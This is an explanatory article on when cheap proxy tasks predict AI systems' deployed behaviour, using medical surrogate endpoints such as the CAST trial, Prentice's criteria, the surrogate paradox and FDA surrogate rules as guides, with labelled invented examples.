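# When Cheap Proxy Tasks Predict How AI Systems Behave in Deployment

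## What is a proxy task, and what can medicine teach about it?

People test AI systems to learn how they will behave in use, usually with tasks simpler than the ones the systems will face. Suppose a team is putting a vision-language model (a model that takes in images as well as text) into a household robot and wants to know what the model will do when the camera shows a person in danger. Real photographs of such scenes are hard to obtain, so the team describes each scene in a paragraph, asks the model what it would do, and uses the answers to predict how it will respond to real photographs.

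Much published testing works this way. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, note that most tests of models' moral choices are text-only questionnaires. They gave six models the same dilemmas as text, as a caption the model had written itself, and as a picture. The most extreme of the six, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, chose to sacrifice some people for others about 10 percent of the time when given the text and nearly always when given the picture. The pictures were game-style renderings, so they were themselves a proxy for photographs. *ABHBench* (2026) tested twelve models on a single dilemma, once as bare text and once with images and a surrounding story, and nine of them chose differently at a significance threshold of p < 0.1. That threshold is loose, but only about one model in twelve would meet it by chance alone. Because the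 story changed along with the images, the images alone can't be assumed to explain the whole difference.

The written scenes are a *proxy task*, a cheaper or simpler test that people use to infer how an AI system behaves in a real setting. The *target behaviour* is what the system does with the real inputs, tools, users or environment that the decision is about, in this case the photographs. Often the team also wants to know what a particular change, the *intervention*, would do. The intervention is typically a drug in medicine, while in AI it may be a new model, prompt or training method. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper about when product teams can skip live experiments, also counts a change in how a system retrieves its documents.

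One reason to use proxy tasks is that no one can try a system on every input or under every condition it will meet, which is why *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats benchmarks as proxies. Testing in real use can also take a lot of resources. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes studying AI systems by watching people use them, concedes that standing panels of participants are resource-intensive and suggests that many organisations share one. Real outcomes can also take longer to measure. In Schultzberg's running example, a customer-support agent, the real outcome is a problem that stays solved for seven days, whereas a grader can mark the agent's reply at once.

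Testing a behaviour directly can also be dangerous. For example, an agent tested on a company's live database might wipe it. Other behaviours are rare. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, so testers look for a more frequent behaviour that might be associated with it. *Real-World AI Evaluation* warns that testers may be tempted to measure whatever is easy to count, such as refusals that contain certain keywords.

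### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers relied on proxies long before AI researchers did. An endpoint is the outcome that a clinical trial measures. The *true endpoint* is the outcome that matters to patients: how they feel, how they function, or whether they survive. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that researchers use in its place. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), the glossary that US regulators and health researchers share, adds that researchers expect a surrogate to predict the benefit of interest, but that it does not measure that benefit itself.

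Doctors routinely use blood pressure as a proxy for stroke, bone density for fractures, and pressure inside the eye for loss of sight. In diabetes, they track HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over recent months, as a proxy for damage to small blood vessels years later. In cancer, they measure whether a tumour shrinks and hope that this means the patient will live longer.

Surrogate endpoints can make trials much smaller and shorter. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) compares typical designs. A trial of a heart-attack treatment needs about 4,000 patients and five years if the endpoint is death, but only 200 patients and 90 minutes if the endpoint is whether the blocked artery has reopened. For stroke, a trial needs 25,000 patients and five years, or 200 patients and one or two years with blood pressure as the surrogate.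 *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*, a plain-language guide from the FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends surrogates when the real outcome would take very long to study. It also says that even a well-tested surrogate can mislead, usually because the treatment has other effects that the surrogate does not measure.

Some AI researchers have begun to borrow the idea explicitly. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) describes surrogates as a way to make evaluation cheaper, at the risk of choosing an endpoint that is only correlated with the outcome of interest. In April 1989, cardiologists learned how large that risk can be.

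### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start too early, in the lower chambers of the heart. Most patients barely notice them, but survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly, often from a lethal disturbance of rhythm. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes earlier studies that found this higher risk of sudden death regardless of how well the heart was still pumping. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, were good at suppressing the extra beats, so it seemed that they would save lives.

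Doctors acted on that inference before anyone had tested it. The FDA had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythms and for some milder rhythms that caused symptoms, but physicians were also giving them to people with benign extra beats. Maloney reports the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking either drug in April 1989. Later writers give higher figures. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, say over a quarter of a million a year, and Molenberghs says half a million.

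Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, reduced deaths after a heart attack, but apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. It was therefore unclear whether suppressing the beats did any good in itself, and the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) sponsored a trial to find out. A pilot study that began in 1982 tested four drugs against placebo in 500 patients to see whether the drugs could suppress the beats safely. The full trial, called CAST, began enrolling patients in 1987.

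NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* lists the entry rules. Patients wore a portable heart monitor for at least 18 hours and qualified if it recorded six or more extra beats an hour. They also needed a weakened heart, defined by ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. It had to be 0.55 or less within 90 days of their heart attack, or 0.40 or less after that. People whose rhythm disturbances already caused severe symptoms could not take part.

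The trial's result is unusually hard to explain away because the surrogate had already improved in every patient assigned to an active drug. Before randomisation, every patient took the real drugs in an open phase, to find one that worked. Patients qualified for randomisation only if they tolerated a drug and it reduced their extra beats by at least 80 percent and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90 percent. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) counts 2,309 recruits by the end of March 1989, of whom 1,727, or 75 percent, qualified. The trial then randomly assigned each of them to an active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. If suppressing the extra beats saved lives, it should have done so in the patients who received an active drug.

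On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board saw interim figures showing that, after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart causes killed 17 and 5, and causes outside the heart killed 3 and 5.

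Deaths from all causes were about two and a half times as common on the drugs as on placebo, and deaths and cardiac arrests from disturbed rhythm were more than three times as common. Later accounts, including Fleming and Powers', tend to say that the drugs tripled the death rate, which overstates the rise in deaths from all causes. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that a year after randomisation, 95 percent of the placebo group were alive, compared with 90 percent of those on active drugs.

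Among patients who went through the drug-testing phases of CAST and its successor trial, those whose extra beats were easy to suppress were later less likely to die from disturbed rhythm than those whose beats were hard to suppress (relative risk 0.59). A doctor who only watched patients would have seen suppression and survival go together, and might well have concluded that the drug was working. But easy suppression was a sign that a patient was at lower risk. Fleming and Powers, who quote the maxim "A correlate does not a surrogate make," describe the same problem in cancer, where patients whose tumours shrink outlive those whose tumours do not, perhaps only because stronger patients do better on both counts.

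It is still uncertain why the drugs killed people, but Fleming and Powers suspect effects on the heart that a count of extra beats does not capture. A third drug, moricizine, looked no worse than placebo at first, and the investigators continued testing only that drug in CAST-II. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they changed the entry rules to find patients more prone to serious arrhythmias. They had to stop that trial early too because of excess deaths. But people can overgeneralize evidence against a surrogate, as they can evidence for one. The CAST result covers particular drugs in particular patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* makes what seems a fair complaint that doctors have since applied it to other heart conditions, on which CAST collected no data.

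### Rate, order and direction

CAST tested whether a change made things better or worse (a *direction*). The robot team might want to predict the same thing about a new safety prompt. It might instead want to predict how often the model will behave badly (a *rate*) or which of several models will behave best (an *order*). A proxy that is good for one of these predictions may be useless for another, as the invented figures below illustrate.

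| System | Unsafe answers to written scenes | Unsafe answers to photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 11% |
| Model B | 4% | 15% |
| Model C | 7% | 24% |
| Model A with a new safety prompt | 1% | 14% |

The written test badly underestimates the rate of unsafe answers, since the true figures for the three plain models are between three and six times higher. But it ranks those models correctly, so a team that only had to choose among them could rely on it. The test is also wrong about the safety prompt, in the same way that the proxy in CAST was wrong about the drugs. The prompt halves unsafe answers to written scenes but increases them on photographs.

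Three statistical terms distinguish these cases. *Correlation* is a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two sets of measurements follow a straight line. Models A, B and C score 2, 4 and 7 on one test and 11, 15 and 24 on the other, which gives a correlation of 0.99. The much higher scores on the second test don't lower the correlation, so a high correlation is no evidence that the rates match.

*Rank correlation* (here Spearman's rho) also runs from -1 to 1, but it depends only on the order. With *n* systems and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. If two tests rank four systems the same way except for swapping the top two, Σ*d*² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. With few systems, a high rho can easily arise by chance. A test that ranked three systems at random would have a one-in-six chance of a perfect rho.

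A *treatment effect* is the difference between a measured outcome with an intervention and the same outcome without it. In CAST, the effect on deaths was an increase of 4.8 percentage points (8.3 minus 3.5). In the table, the safety prompt has an effect of minus 1 point on the written scenes and plus 3 on the photographs. No correlation among models A, B and C could have revealed this mismatch, because none of them had the prompt.

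A proxy can also rank models wrongly but still show whether a change made them safer. Suppose model D gives unsafe answers to 10 percent of written scenes and 5 percent of photographs, while model E gives them to 4 percent and 12 percent. The written test ranks the two models in the wrong order for photographs. But if safety training lowers D's rates to 6 and 3 percent and E's to 2 and 7 percent, both models improve on both tests, so a team that only wanted to know whether the training helped could have relied on the written one. Even a proxy that estimates every model's rate to within one percentage point can't reliably show which of two models is safer when their rates differ by half a point.

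Fleming and Powers describe a Swedish trial of two whooping-cough vaccines, in which one cut cases by 85 percent and the other by 58 percent. The less effective vaccine scored higher on two leading antibody measures. Antibodies would have been a reasonable guide to whether either vaccine was better than none, but a bad guide to which one to choose.

They also report a trial in 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease that is almost the reverse. Doctors tracked hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. Patients with a higher hematocrit died less often, whether they were on the standard dose of an anaemia drug or a high dose, so hematocrit did predict their risk. The high dose raised hematocrit, as intended, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30 percent.

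Even a surrogate that gets the direction right does so only for some outcomes, so it has to be judged separately for each one. Across the many trials of blood-pressure drugs that Fleming and Powers review, the effect on blood pressure predicted the effect on stroke very well, on heart attacks less well, and on heart failure poorly.

The same goes for a benchmark, and Schultzberg thinks this is where AI evaluators most often go wrong. They usually validate a test by checking that its grader agrees with human graders, or that it ranks a set of models as people would. Both checks are useful, but a team about to change its prompt needs to know whether the change will help or hurt users, and neither check tests whether past changes that raised the score also helped them.

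## When does an effect on a surrogate reveal the effect on the real outcome?

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the first formal answer to this question. Researchers at the time mostly called a measurement a surrogate if it correlated well with the true endpoint and made biological sense. Prentice proposed a stricter rule, under which a measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether two treatments affect it differently is also a valid test of whether they affect the true endpoint differently. The rule concerns whether there is an effect and ignores its size, because Prentice thought a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply.

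To make the rule checkable, call the treatment *Z* (1 for the drug, 0 for placebo), the surrogate *S* and the true outcome *T*. Prentice's central condition is

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*), or *T* ⊥ *Z* | *S* for short.

The true outcome *T* is independent of the treatment *Z* given the surrogate *S*. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient took doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome. In a trial of a blood-pressure drug, for instance, patients with a reading of 130 must have the same risk of stroke whether or not they took the drug. The idea behind the condition is *unit-level surrogacy*, meaning that within one trial, the treatment affects the true outcome only through the surrogate. Prentice also required *S* to help predict *T*, and excluded treatments whose effects on *S* cancel out exactly, raising some patients' risk as much as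 they lower others'.

Prentice's main example shows how demanding this is. Colleagues in Seattle wanted to evaluate breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of waiting for deaths. For this to work, the risk of dying from breast cancer must be the same with or without screening, both among women who have such a diagnosis and among women who don't. The definition of "advanced" must therefore be broad enough that nearly every dangerous tumour is diagnosed as advanced, but narrow enough that earlier screening no longer makes any difference to women with the diagnosis. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

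A measurement that passes the test is a surrogate only for the treatments being compared. Prentice thought that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, partly because a large American trial had reduced its participants' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in heart disease deaths.

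### Checking the condition in one trial

Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, set out how researchers usually apply Prentice's criteria. They check that the treatment changes *S*, that it changes *T*, that *S* predicts *T*, and that *S* captures the treatment's full effect on *T*. For this last check they fit a regression,

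*T* = *μ* + *β*<sub>S</sub>*Z* + *γS* + error,

and see whether *β*<sub>S</sub>, the part of the treatment effect left over once *S* is in the equation, differs significantly from zero. If it doesn't, the surrogate passes.

But a test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose that among patients with a good surrogate value, 4 percent die on placebo and 10 percent on the drug, so the drug does harm that the surrogate does not reflect. A trial with 100 patients in each group might have 30 such patients on placebo and 80 on the drug, with about one death against eight. If the drug were harmless, chance would still produce a split at least that bad for the drug about one time in four. The surrogate would therefore pass, because the trial was too small to detect the harm. Requiring a significant effect on *T* creates a different problem, because it excludes every trial that found no such effect,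 even when the surrogate correctly showed none either.

Freedman and colleagues suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate captures, instead of testing whether it captures everything. If *β* is the treatment's total effect on the real outcome *T*, and *β*<sub>S</sub> is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, their *proportion explained* is (*β* − *β*<sub>S</sub>)/*β*, which equals 1 for a perfect surrogate. Molenberghs and colleagues found this unsatisfactory too. The estimate becomes unstable when the total effect is small, its margin of error is usually wide, and it can fall below 0 or exceed 1, so it isn't really a proportion.

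A very large trial would solve the problem of chance, but it would not show that the treatment affects the real outcome through the surrogate. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start. But researchers measure the surrogate after treatment has begun, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) points out, so randomisation does not ensure that patients who end up with a good surrogate value are alike across the two groups.

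For example, suppose half of all patients are robust, with a 4 percent risk of death, and half are frail, with a 10 percent risk. All of them start with a symptom that does no harm itself. On placebo, it clears up in the robust patients and persists in the frail ones. Drug A clears it up in everyone and also thins the blood, which cuts every patient's risk by 3 points, to 1 percent for the robust and 7 percent for the frail. Symptom-free patients on drug A die at an average rate of 4 percent, the same as symptom-free patients on placebo. The data therefore satisfy Prentice's condition, and clearing up the symptom seems to have saved lives. Drug B clears up the symptom equally well but does not thin the blood. Someone relying on the surrogate would predict that 4 percent of patients on drug B will die, but the true rate is 7 percent, the same as for all patients on placebo.

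### The surrogate paradox

Drug B doesn't improve the true outcome. A drug can also make the true outcome worse while improving a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. Here is an invented example.

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose symptom is suppressed | 30% | 80% |
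| Deaths among patients with suppression | 4% | 10% |
| Deaths among patients without suppression | 10% | 16% |
| Deaths among all patients | 8.2% | 11.2% |

The drug suppresses the symptom in 80 percent of patients, compared with 30 percent on placebo, but it also adds 6 points to every patient's risk of death through an unrelated path. Deaths come to 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 percent on placebo and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 = 11.2 percent on the drug. Without the added harm, better suppression would have cut deaths to 5.2 percent, a benefit of 3 points. Any direct harm above 3 points would therefore make the drug worse than placebo.

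The harm could not have been detected from the surrogate alone. Suppression became much more common, and in both groups the patients who had it died less often than those who did not, by the same 6 points. Detecting the harm requires counting deaths and comparing the groups at the same surrogate value (4 percent against 10). The proportion explained is (3 − 6)/3, or minus 100 percent.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three situations that can produce the paradox, and a direct effect of this kind is the easiest to picture. Another is a common cause of the surrogate and the outcome. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, give a simple model. Let *X* be a background trait such as general health, which half the patients have (*X* = 1) and half lack (*X* = 0), and let

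*S* = *Z* + *aX* + noise and *T* = −*Z* + *aX* + noise.

The treatment raises the surrogate *S* by 1 and lowers the outcome *T* by 1, and the surrogate has no influence on the outcome. With half the patients on treatment and noise of variance 1, the correlation between *S* and *T* is 0.25(*a*² − 1)/(1.25 + 0.25*a*²), where *a* is the effect of health on both measurements. The correlation is 0.94 when *a* is 10, and it approaches 1 as *a* grows, because health then affects both measurements far more than the treatment does. A common cause can make a surrogate look good even when raising the surrogate is what harms patients.

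The paradox can also arise when the drug has no side effects and suppression never hurts anyone, if the drug increases suppression in patients who don't benefit from it and reduces it in patients who do. Suppose the symptom is harmless in 80 percent of patients, who have a 5 percent risk of death with or without it. In the other 20 percent, the risk is 5 percent if the symptom is suppressed and 30 percent if it isn't. The drug raises the suppression rate from 30 to 80 percent in the first group and lowers it from 60 to 20 percent in the second. Overall, suppression rises from 36 to 68 percent, and deaths rise from 7 to 9 percent.

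When patients respond differently to a drug, the surrogate can be a poor guide to whom to treat, even if the drug improves both measures for everyone. In another of Xu and colleagues' models, the patients whose surrogate improves most have the smallest improvement in the true outcome. Suppose the drug improves the surrogate by 2 + *X* and the outcome by 2 − *X*, where *X* is now spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there is only enough of the drug for half the patients. Giving it to those with the largest surrogate gains improves the outcome by an average of 1.25 among those treated, compared with 1.5 if patients were chosen at random.

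*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives one set of three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. First, better surrogate values must go with better outcomes within each group. Second, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate in the good direction, not just its average. Third, among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the treatment must do at least as well as those off it. The drug in the table breaks only the third condition, which nobody can check in a new trial that measures only the surrogate.

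Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, accept that limit and ask how wrong the assumptions would have to be for the treatment to do harm. They start from an old study that measured both *S* and *T* and a new one that measured only *S*. They then vary how far the relationship between *S* and *T* departs from the one in the old study, and calculate how plausible it is that the new treatment does harm. The answer depends on how large a departure the researcher thinks possible, which the researcher has to state.

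### Principal stratification

Frangakis and Rubin (2002) tried to fix the problem of comparing unlike patients by grouping patients according to what their surrogate would do under each treatment. Weir and Taylor (2022) review this method, called *principal stratification*, in *Informed decision‐making*. If the surrogate is whether a symptom is suppressed, there are four kinds of patient: those who would have suppression on both drug and placebo, on neither, only on the drug, or only on placebo. Treatment can't change a patient's kind, because the kind is defined by what would happen under both treatments, so comparing drug with placebo within one kind is as fair as the original randomisation. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that with a good surrogate, treatment should have little or no effect on the true outcome among patients whose surrogate would be the same either way.

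The drug in the table fails badly in this respect. If it never brings the symptom back, 30 percent of patients would have the symptom suppressed with or without the drug, 20 percent would have it suppressed in neither case, and 50 percent would have it suppressed only with the drug. Assuming that suppression is what lowers risk, it lowers the death rate in the last group by 6 points, but the drug's other effects raise it by 6, so the rate doesn't change. In the other half of patients, whose surrogate the drug does not affect, the death rate rises by 6 points. The average across all patients is the 3-point increase in the table.

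Researchers can't tell which patients' symptoms the drug changed. Someone who takes the drug and loses the symptom might have lost it anyway, and researchers see only one of the two results, so they need further assumptions to infer the other. Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox is possible even then, because the definition restricts only what happens when the surrogate stays the same, so a change in the surrogate could still help or hurt. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, extended the method to estimate how well a treatment's effects on the surrogate predict its effects on the outcome.

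### Treating each trial as one data point

Buyse, Molenberghs and their colleagues took a more practical approach. If the aim is to predict a new drug's effect on *T* from its effect on *S*, researchers can look at how well such predictions would have worked for earlier drugs. That takes many trials that measured both. For each trial *i*, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *α*<sub>i</sub>, and its effect on the true outcome, *β*<sub>i</sub>. Each trial then supplies one point on a graph, and they fit a line through the points:

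*β*<sub>i</sub> = *θ*<sub>0</sub> + *θ*<sub>1</sub>*α*<sub>i</sub> + error.

The full version also uses the average surrogate value in each trial's control group. The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in *β*<sub>i</sub> that the line explains, from 0 (no help in predicting) to 1 (perfect prediction). When it is high, effects on the surrogate predict effects on the true outcome across many interventions, which is called *trial-level surrogacy*.

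Molenberghs and colleagues also report an individual-level *R²*, the squared correlation between *S* and *T* among patients after adjusting for treatment and trial. Many papers call this individual-level surrogacy, but it is only a correlation, a much weaker condition than the unit-level surrogacy Prentice meant. The individual-level *R²* can differ greatly from the trial-level one. In the six invented trials below, the true outcome is how well patients function after a year, and every entry is the drug's effect in points on a 100-point scale.

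| Trial | Effect on surrogate A | Effect on surrogate B | Effect on functioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +9 | +3 |
| 2 | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +6 | +11 | +4 |
| 4 | +8 | +2 | 0 |
| 5 | +10 | +8 | +2 |
| 6 | +12 | +5 | +1 |

Suppose among the patients in each trial, surrogate A has a correlation of 0.8 with functioning and surrogate B only 0.4. A doctor predicting how a particular patient will fare should look at A. But the trial-level *R²* is 0.02 for A and 0.98 for B, so a company testing a seventh drug should ignore A. This could happen if A mostly reflects how healthy patients were to begin with, while B is a noisy measurement of something the drugs act on. The noise makes B a poor guide to any one patient but averages out over a whole trial.

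There is no obvious *R²* at which a surrogate becomes good enough. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, relay a related objection from Gail and colleagues. Researchers who measure *T* directly can make the error as small as they like by enlarging the trial, but if they predict *T* from *S*, some uncertainty remains however many patients they recruit, unless *R²* is exactly 1.

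Burzykowski and Buyse therefore proposed the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit at a stated level of confidence. For surrogate B, the line is roughly *β* = −1.3 + 0.46*α*, so the predicted benefit is above zero once a drug raises B by about 2.8 points. A drug that raised B by 4 points would have a predicted benefit of about 0.6 points, but the 95 percent interval would run from −0.4 to 1.5. The threshold is about 4.8 points, where the whole interval rises above zero. Surrogate A has no threshold, because no improvement in it, however large, would predict a benefit with that confidence. These calculations treat each trial's effects as exactly known, but the effects are estimates, and allowing for this usually raises the threshold.

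The threshold is more useful than *R²* for making decisions, partly because a high *R²* does not rule out the paradox. In trial 2, the drug improved surrogate B by a point but made patients function worse, even though B's *R²* is almost perfect. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues explain how to estimate the probability of such a reversal in the next trial, using a method by Elliott and colleagues. That probability depends on the size of the effects as well as their correlation. A reversal is a real possibility when drugs of some kind usually have only a small effect on the outcome, even if the correlation is very strong, and it is unlikely when the effects on both measures are usually large, even if the correlation is weak. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) objects that existing measures of this risk rely on strong modelling assumptions,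 such as normally distributed outcomes.

Researchers can also test the predictions more directly by hiding one trial's true outcome, predicting it from the surrogate and the remaining trials, and checking whether the real result falls inside the predicted interval. In *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) repeat this for every trial. If trial 6 in the table is the hidden one, the prediction from surrogate B and the other five trials is that functioning will improve by 1.05 points, and it actually improves by 1.

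Real surrogates can be as lopsided as surrogate A. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses women who take drugs for breast cancer before surgery. Some have a pathological complete response, meaning that the tissue removed in surgery contains no remaining cancer. In an analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, these women had relapses and other such events at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But the trial-level *R²* was 0.03 (95 percent interval 0 to 0.25), so knowing that one treatment produced more complete responses than another was almost no help in predicting which would keep more women free of cancer.

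Critics replied that the analysis covered only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments and mixed several types of breast cancer. These are good reasons to doubt the 0.03 figure for any particular type of drug. Some critics also argued that the strong association among patients was enough to make complete response a surrogate. Buyse and colleagues reject this, and they are surely right, because flaws in the analysis of trials don't make a correlation among patients evidence about treatments.

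They contrast this with drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with too much of a growth-promoting protein. There the surrogate was the time until a patient relapsed or died, and the true endpoint was survival. The trial-level *R²* was 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1.00) across eight trials with 21,480 patients, after the researchers left out one outlying trial. A fifth of such patients relapse or die within about six years, but it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using the surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

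A trial-level *R²* can also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease got worse was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an *R²* of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. The two intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Buyse and colleagues point to the growing number of treatments that patients could receive after their disease got worse. The same thing can happen whenever doctors act on the surrogate. If they give stronger drugs to women whose tumours did not disappear, the women who had the worse first treatment may catch up, and the first treatment's effect on survival shrinks even if the surrogate was a true cause of survival.

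All these figures describe past treatments. A drug that works in a new way may have side effects that none of the earlier drugs had, even if the *R²* among those drugs is high. The evidence covers an *intervention class*, the set of comparable changes for which researchers have validated the surrogate, and someone has to judge whether a new treatment belongs to it.

### Combining several surrogates

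If a single surrogate misses part of a treatment's effect, an obvious remedy is to measure more things. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed this idea for economics, where the outcome of interest may be a person's earnings over a lifetime. They use two sets of data. An experiment records who received the treatment and several short-term outcomes. A separate, observational dataset records the same short-term outcomes and the long-term one. From the observational data they estimate the expected long-term outcome for each combination of short-term results,

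index = E(*T* | *S*<sub>1</sub>, *S*<sub>2</sub>, …, *S*<sub>k</sub>).

They then calculate this *surrogate index* for everyone in the experiment. They estimate the long-term effect as the average index in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

An index could have shown that the drug in the first table was harmful. Suppose the drug's 6 points of harm came from a side effect that a blood test can detect, that occurs in 60 percent of patients on the drug and none on placebo, and that raises the risk of death by 10 points wherever it occurs. An index built from both measures would put a patient's risk of death at 10 percent, minus 6 points for suppression, plus 10 points for the side effect. The drug raises the suppression rate by 50 percentage points, which lowers the average index by 3 points, and raises the side effect rate by 60 points, which increases the average index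 by 6. The index therefore correctly predicts a 3-point increase in deaths.

Besides random assignment in the experiment, the method needs two assumptions. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set of short-term outcomes. Given all of them, the treatment makes no further difference to the long-term outcome. Using more measures makes it more likely, but not certain, that they cover every path by which the treatment works. *Comparability* means that the short-term outcomes predict the long-term one in the same way in both datasets. If nobody in the observational data had ever had the drug's side effect, the researcher could not learn that it was worth 10 points.

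Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training programme that randomly assigned unemployed people in the late 1980s and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, where the programme worked best, an index built from employment in the first six quarters predicted the effect on average employment over nine years very closely. Averaging employment to date would have needed more than six years of data to come within the margin of error of the nine-year result, and using employment in any single quarter gave a badly biased estimate. The Riverside index also predicted the long-term effects in Los Angeles, Oakland and San Diego, where the programmes worked differently and had smaller effects.

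The index was also more precise, with a standard error 35 percent smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years. Athey and colleagues conclude that it would be better to ignore the later data even when they are available, because if surrogacy holds, outcomes after the sixth quarter only add noise to the estimate of the treatment effect. But surrogacy is a strong assumption, and a researcher would need the later data to check it.

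Researchers can't test the three assumptions together with short-term data alone, but as time passes they can test part of the argument by using the earliest measurements to predict slightly later ones. This is easiest when, as in California, the surrogates and the final outcome are the same quantity at different dates. Athey and colleagues leave open whether test scores and other childhood measures could predict adult earnings equally well. They propose that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results across several studies, so that evaluators of the next job-training programme could use one that had already worked for other programmes.

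## How do drug regulators use surrogates, and how well has it worked?

The FDA sorts surrogates into three categories, which the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines by the strength of the evidence. Researchers are still evaluating a *candidate* surrogate, and it can't support approval. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale, but not enough clinical data to show that drugs that improve it also help patients. It can support *accelerated approval*, which lets a company sell a drug early but requires the company to test afterwards whether the drug helps patients. A *validated* surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A drug that improves it can get traditional approval even if the company never measures that benefit directly.

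Validating a surrogate usually requires several randomised trials in which treatments' effects on the surrogate predicted their effects on the outcome. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) says that observational studies can add support but generally aren't enough on their own. It allows exceptions when the surrogate is part of the disease process itself. Hepatitis C damages the liver so slowly that regulators use a surrogate, the absence of the virus 12 weeks after treatment. They accept it mainly because many observational studies have linked it to better health later.

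Validated surrogates also solve an ethical problem. Doctors already have effective drugs for high blood pressure, so researchers can't give patients a placebo for years and count the strokes. Surrogates are now routine. According to FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency based 45 percent of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on one. In cancer the share is higher still, at 94 percent of approvals in 2020 by the count in AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?*

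### Context of use

The FDA accepts a surrogate only for a particular *context of use*, a statement of how developers will use the measurement and for what regulatory purpose. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* therefore has columns for the disease, the patients and how the drug works. Here are six of its rows, slightly simplified.

| Disease | Patients | Surrogate | Kind of drug | Approval |
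|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | People with HIV | No detectable HIV RNA in the blood | Antiviral | Traditional |
| HIV | People with HIV who have already taken many drugs | HIV RNA falls by more than 0.5 log | Antiviral | Traditional |
| HIV | People at high risk of catching HIV through sex | HIV antibodies in the blood | Antiviral | Traditional |
| Osteoporosis | Men | Bone mineral density | Three named kinds | Traditional |
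| Duchenne muscular dystrophy | People with certain mutations | Dystrophin in muscle | Antisense drug | Accelerated |
| Breast cancer | People with breast cancer | Pathological complete response | Any | Accelerated |

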